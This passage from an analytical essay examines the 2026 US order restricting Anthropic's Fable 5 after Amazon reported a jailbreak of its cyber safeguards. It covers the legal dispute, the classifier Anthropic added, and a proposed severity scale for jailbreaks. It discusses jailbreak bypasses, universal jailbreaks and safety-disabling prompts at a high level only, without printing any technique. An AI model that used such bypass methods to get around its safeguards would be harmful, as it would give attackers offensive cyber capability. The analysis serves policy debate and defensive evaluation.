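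Amazon's report may have prompted the order but been only part of the reason for it. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut off one such company quickly when asked, but the episode damaged trust. The National Security Agency was reportedly already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

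### The reasons officials gave

Under Secretary Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, has given the fullest statement on the record. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's civilian testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He did not describe what CAISI had found before 12 June, so it is unclear whether the order was based on any government test of the jailbreak.

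An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is a reason to control a whole class of models, and it would apply even if Amazon had never found a jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking gave Axios a different reason, saying that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated and shown a "lack of seriousness" about the release.

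A third possibility is that someone was already misusing Fable 5. The Executive Brief repeats a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. The evidence for that suspicion isn't public. Existing misuse would be a much better reason to act within hours than the jailbreak alone, because delay would give the attacker more time.

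Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that Amazon keeps such conversations private. Fortune could not establish whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies. If so, Jassy, who raised the alarm, partly agreed with Anthropic that the problem was not unique to Fable 5.

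Some critics suspected that security wasn't the real motive for the order. The administration had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Senator Mark Warner said the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether security concerns were driving the order, as CyberScoop reports. This history is a good reason to want the evidence published, but it doesn't show that the officials' concern was insincere, especially since the same administration restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

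### The legal basis

Lutnick's letter cited two legal authorities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets it inform a particular company that specific exports need a licence. The letter also cited an "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence, according to The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*.

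Lawyers call this second kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It is quick because, as Kessler explained, it doesn't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application involves. It fits this case loosely, because the stated worry was foreign military intelligence but the order covered a French hospital and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have exported anything. The models stayed on its servers, and foreign users sent prompts and received answers. An essay for the Harvard Law Review treats whether that is an export as unsettled. Export-control experts quoted by the Miami Herald said that the regulations do not control remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of technology-transfer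 rules to cover merely using a model.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He thought the legal authorities it cited were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. He also thought the order might conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. On 18 June, members of Congress raised the matter with Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) calls the action a significant new application of export-control powers, with consequences for the wider industry.

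None of this helped Anthropic much at the time. Lutnick's letter warned of criminal and civil penalties, so the company complied before arguing against the order. Lifting the order removed the urgency but did not settle whether the order had been lawful.

### The dispute, link by link

The two sides agreed on much of what the Amazon researchers had observed. They disagreed about almost everything that followed from it.

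| Link | The government's position | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Score | a trusted partner got past Fable 5's safeguards | true, for a small number of simple flaws |
| Capability claim | the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities of a Mythos-level model | weaker public models can do the same |
| Risk estimate | foreign military intelligence might use the models | about the same as for models already on the market |
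| Judgment | unacceptable until Anthropic fixes it | a narrow jailbreak does not justify recalling a product |
| Restriction | no foreign users without a licence | keep the model available, monitor it and fix jailbreaks as they appear |

Anthropic tested its capability claim by giving the same code to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities.

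This is strong evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. If even Haiku 4.5 could complete the hardest item in the report, the tasks were too easy to distinguish an ordinary model from an exceptional one, just as the METR tasks had become too easy for the strongest models. To learn whether the technique could give access to Mythos-level abilities, a tester would have to try it on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

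The government had not published better evidence. A jailbreak that works on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, or the classifiers might block it once the request became dangerous. Officials seem to have assumed it would work on hard flaws, a precaution that could be reasonable for a day or two while someone tested it.

Independent security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Fortune (2026), she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk that attackers would use it. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions a normal defender would ask. GeekWire lists Andrew Morris, founder of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, among the independent experts who doubted the finding's severity.

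The open letter is a judgment about acceptable risk from people who know the field, not further evidence about the jailbreak. Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that professionals would stake their reputations on the view that "whatever the paper says", it did not justify weakening defences. That view doesn't depend on the details of Amazon's results. Most of the signatories work for organisations that would benefit from having the model, though this is partly why they know its value to defenders.

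At the fourth link, both sides' standards were hard to accept. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, and it is probably right, because every safeguard in use has such jailbreaks. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer can supply. But in its argument, Anthropic doesn't say how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall, and a company whose product is under suspicion isn't the ideal judge of that.

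The government's choice is hardest to defend at the final step. Officials could have asked Anthropic to send all cyber requests to an older model while it worked on a fix, or to require proof of identity for certain functions. Either option would have addressed the jailbreak and left hundreds of millions of people free to use Fable 5 for other work. The nationality rule also didn't match the stated danger very well, since Anthropic says it already blocked access from adversary countries. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Speed is an advantage in an emergency, but the government kept the same blunt measure in place for more than two weeks.

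### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post is the only source for that endorsement. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but that claim doesn't appear in Anthropic's post.

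The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Resilient Cyber reports that its author triggered one by asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and was switched to Opus 4.8. In a follow-up post after the model's return, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and waste computing power. Anthropic says it will keep refining the classifier to reduce these mistakes.

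The company also made four commitments to the government:

- **Early access:** officials can test the most capable models and their safeguards before release, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- **Information:** Anthropic will report significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly, and share its threat intelligence before publishing it.
- **Research:** it will set up teams for joint work and provide computing power for government tests.
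- **Common standards:** it will help write a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic presents some of this as a continuation of nearly two years of joint testing. The government already had access to Fable 5 before launch, and a source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object when Anthropic notified them of the release date. More access would therefore not have prevented the June dispute unless Anthropic and the government had also agreed on which test results should stop a launch.

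### Whether the changes answered the concern

If the concern was the particular technique Amazon reported, the new classifier mostly dealt with it. An attacker who kept retrying might still get through, but monitoring should catch a user who triggers the classifier that often.

If the concern was that foreign intelligence services might reach Mythos-level abilities by some route, the classifier did much less to address it. The underlying model hadn't changed, and a high success rate against one known technique is weak evidence that the classifier would block the next one. CNAS describes an automated method AISI developed in February 2026 that made jailbreaks easier to find for models whose inner workings attackers can't see. That April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours.

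CAISI's reported opinion doesn't explain the reversal either, because by Anthropic's account CAISI was impressed with both the old safeguards and the new ones. If CAISI was right about the old safeguards, the case for the original order was weak, but if they were inadequate, its praise for the new ones is less reassuring. It would help to have CAISI's own report, with the number of attempts, the types of attack and the success rate before and after the change.

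Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that many weaker models could do. If so, the classifier that blocks it made nobody much safer and made Fable 5 worse for programmers. Anthropic may have accepted this to get its product back, which would be understandable, but then the classifier is better evidence that the negotiation succeeded than that the risk fell.

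The commitments addressed the government's other complaints more directly. Officials who thought Anthropic had been dismissive now had a promise of quick notification and a round-the-clock team monitoring the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. They also had a say over which organisations could use Mythos 5. The administration appears not to have published the evidence behind its decision to lift the controls, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave to the new classifier and how much to these promises.

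### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic concluded that the industry needed an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

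- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for. One that works for a single vulnerability scores 0.
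- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took specialists months to find, or that only a trusted reporter knows, gets 0.

The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level, which staff may raise but not lower. They might raise it when the model has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software. If capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

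Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while getting a model to produce a textbook attack on a database is rated CJS-0.

The table scores a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell, the 2021 software flaw that every scanner now detects, and compares it with Amazon's technique. The scores are invented and use an assumed scale of 0 to 4 for every axis.

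| Axis | Log4Shell, before anyone knew of it | Log4Shell today | Amazon's technique, on Anthropic's account | Amazon's technique, on a sceptic's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Breadth | 0 | not scored | not scored | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | not scored | not scored | 2 |
| Discoverability | 0 | not scored | not scored | 4 |
| Result | 7 points, and staff could raise the level | CJS-0 | CJS-0 | 9 points |

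The model's output is the same in both Log4Shell columns. Anthropic's comment on the difference is that "the baseline moved".

Anthropic says weaker public models could do everything in the Amazon report. On that account, capability gain is 0, so the other three axes don't count and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. A sceptic who thinks Fable 5 saved an attacker a little time compared with those models would score capability gain as 1. The other three axes would then count too. The technique found flaws in several programs and took some manual work, and newspapers had described it. A one-point disagreement on capability gain therefore moves the total from 0 to more than half the maximum.

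The scores also show a weakness in adding the axes together. The sceptic's total is higher for a well-known trick with a slight benefit than for a secret way to find one of the worst flaws in the history of software. Staff can correct the second score by raising it, but the rules don't let them lower the first. Multiplying capability gain by the other factors would avoid this problem, since a small gain would then keep the whole score small.

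Measuring a jailbreak's gain against current tools also brings back the problem of risk creep, because jailbreaks can keep getting more useful to attackers while their scores stay low.

### Who should score a jailbreak, and what a score permits

Anthropic led the drafting of the scale, and by its own account, the incident that had just caused the suspension of its best products would rank at the bottom. The scale could still be sound, because capability gain is a sensible first criterion and Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, is one of the partners. But the partners are all companies that build or sell AI models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, and favors moving the work to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit software security group that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. Its author discloses being a founding member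 of that project.

CNAS would have the government do the scoring. In its proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from several companies and rate it on four axes of their own:

- how many kinds of request it works for;
- whether it survives long conversations and agent tasks;
- how dangerous the unlocked material is;
- how many people could obtain it.

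The second of these matters because an agent can act on what it finds, and Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent. Testing across models would also have shown, without relying on Anthropic, whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything extra, which was the main factual question of June 2026.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, shows the limits of any such score. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to decide how quickly to repair flaws. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by severity score alone worked no better than picking at random, because the scores ignore whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected machine does. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced the score-based deadlines with a decision procedure that accounts for such facts. The danger of a jailbreak also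 depends on context, since the same trick is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a shop's customer-service chatbot.

The CJS draft attaches some action to its severity levels, but only for developers. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. The draft doesn't specify at which level a government could order a model offline, who would check the score, or how long the order could last. CNAS wants stronger responses to more severe jailbreaks, ranging from a patch to the end of public access, but accepts that its process would only inform the government's decision.

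Anthropic argued on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Until Congress passes such a statute, a CJS-4 rating wouldn't give the Commerce Secretary any power he lacked on 12 June, and he could send the same letter again even after a CJS-0 rating.
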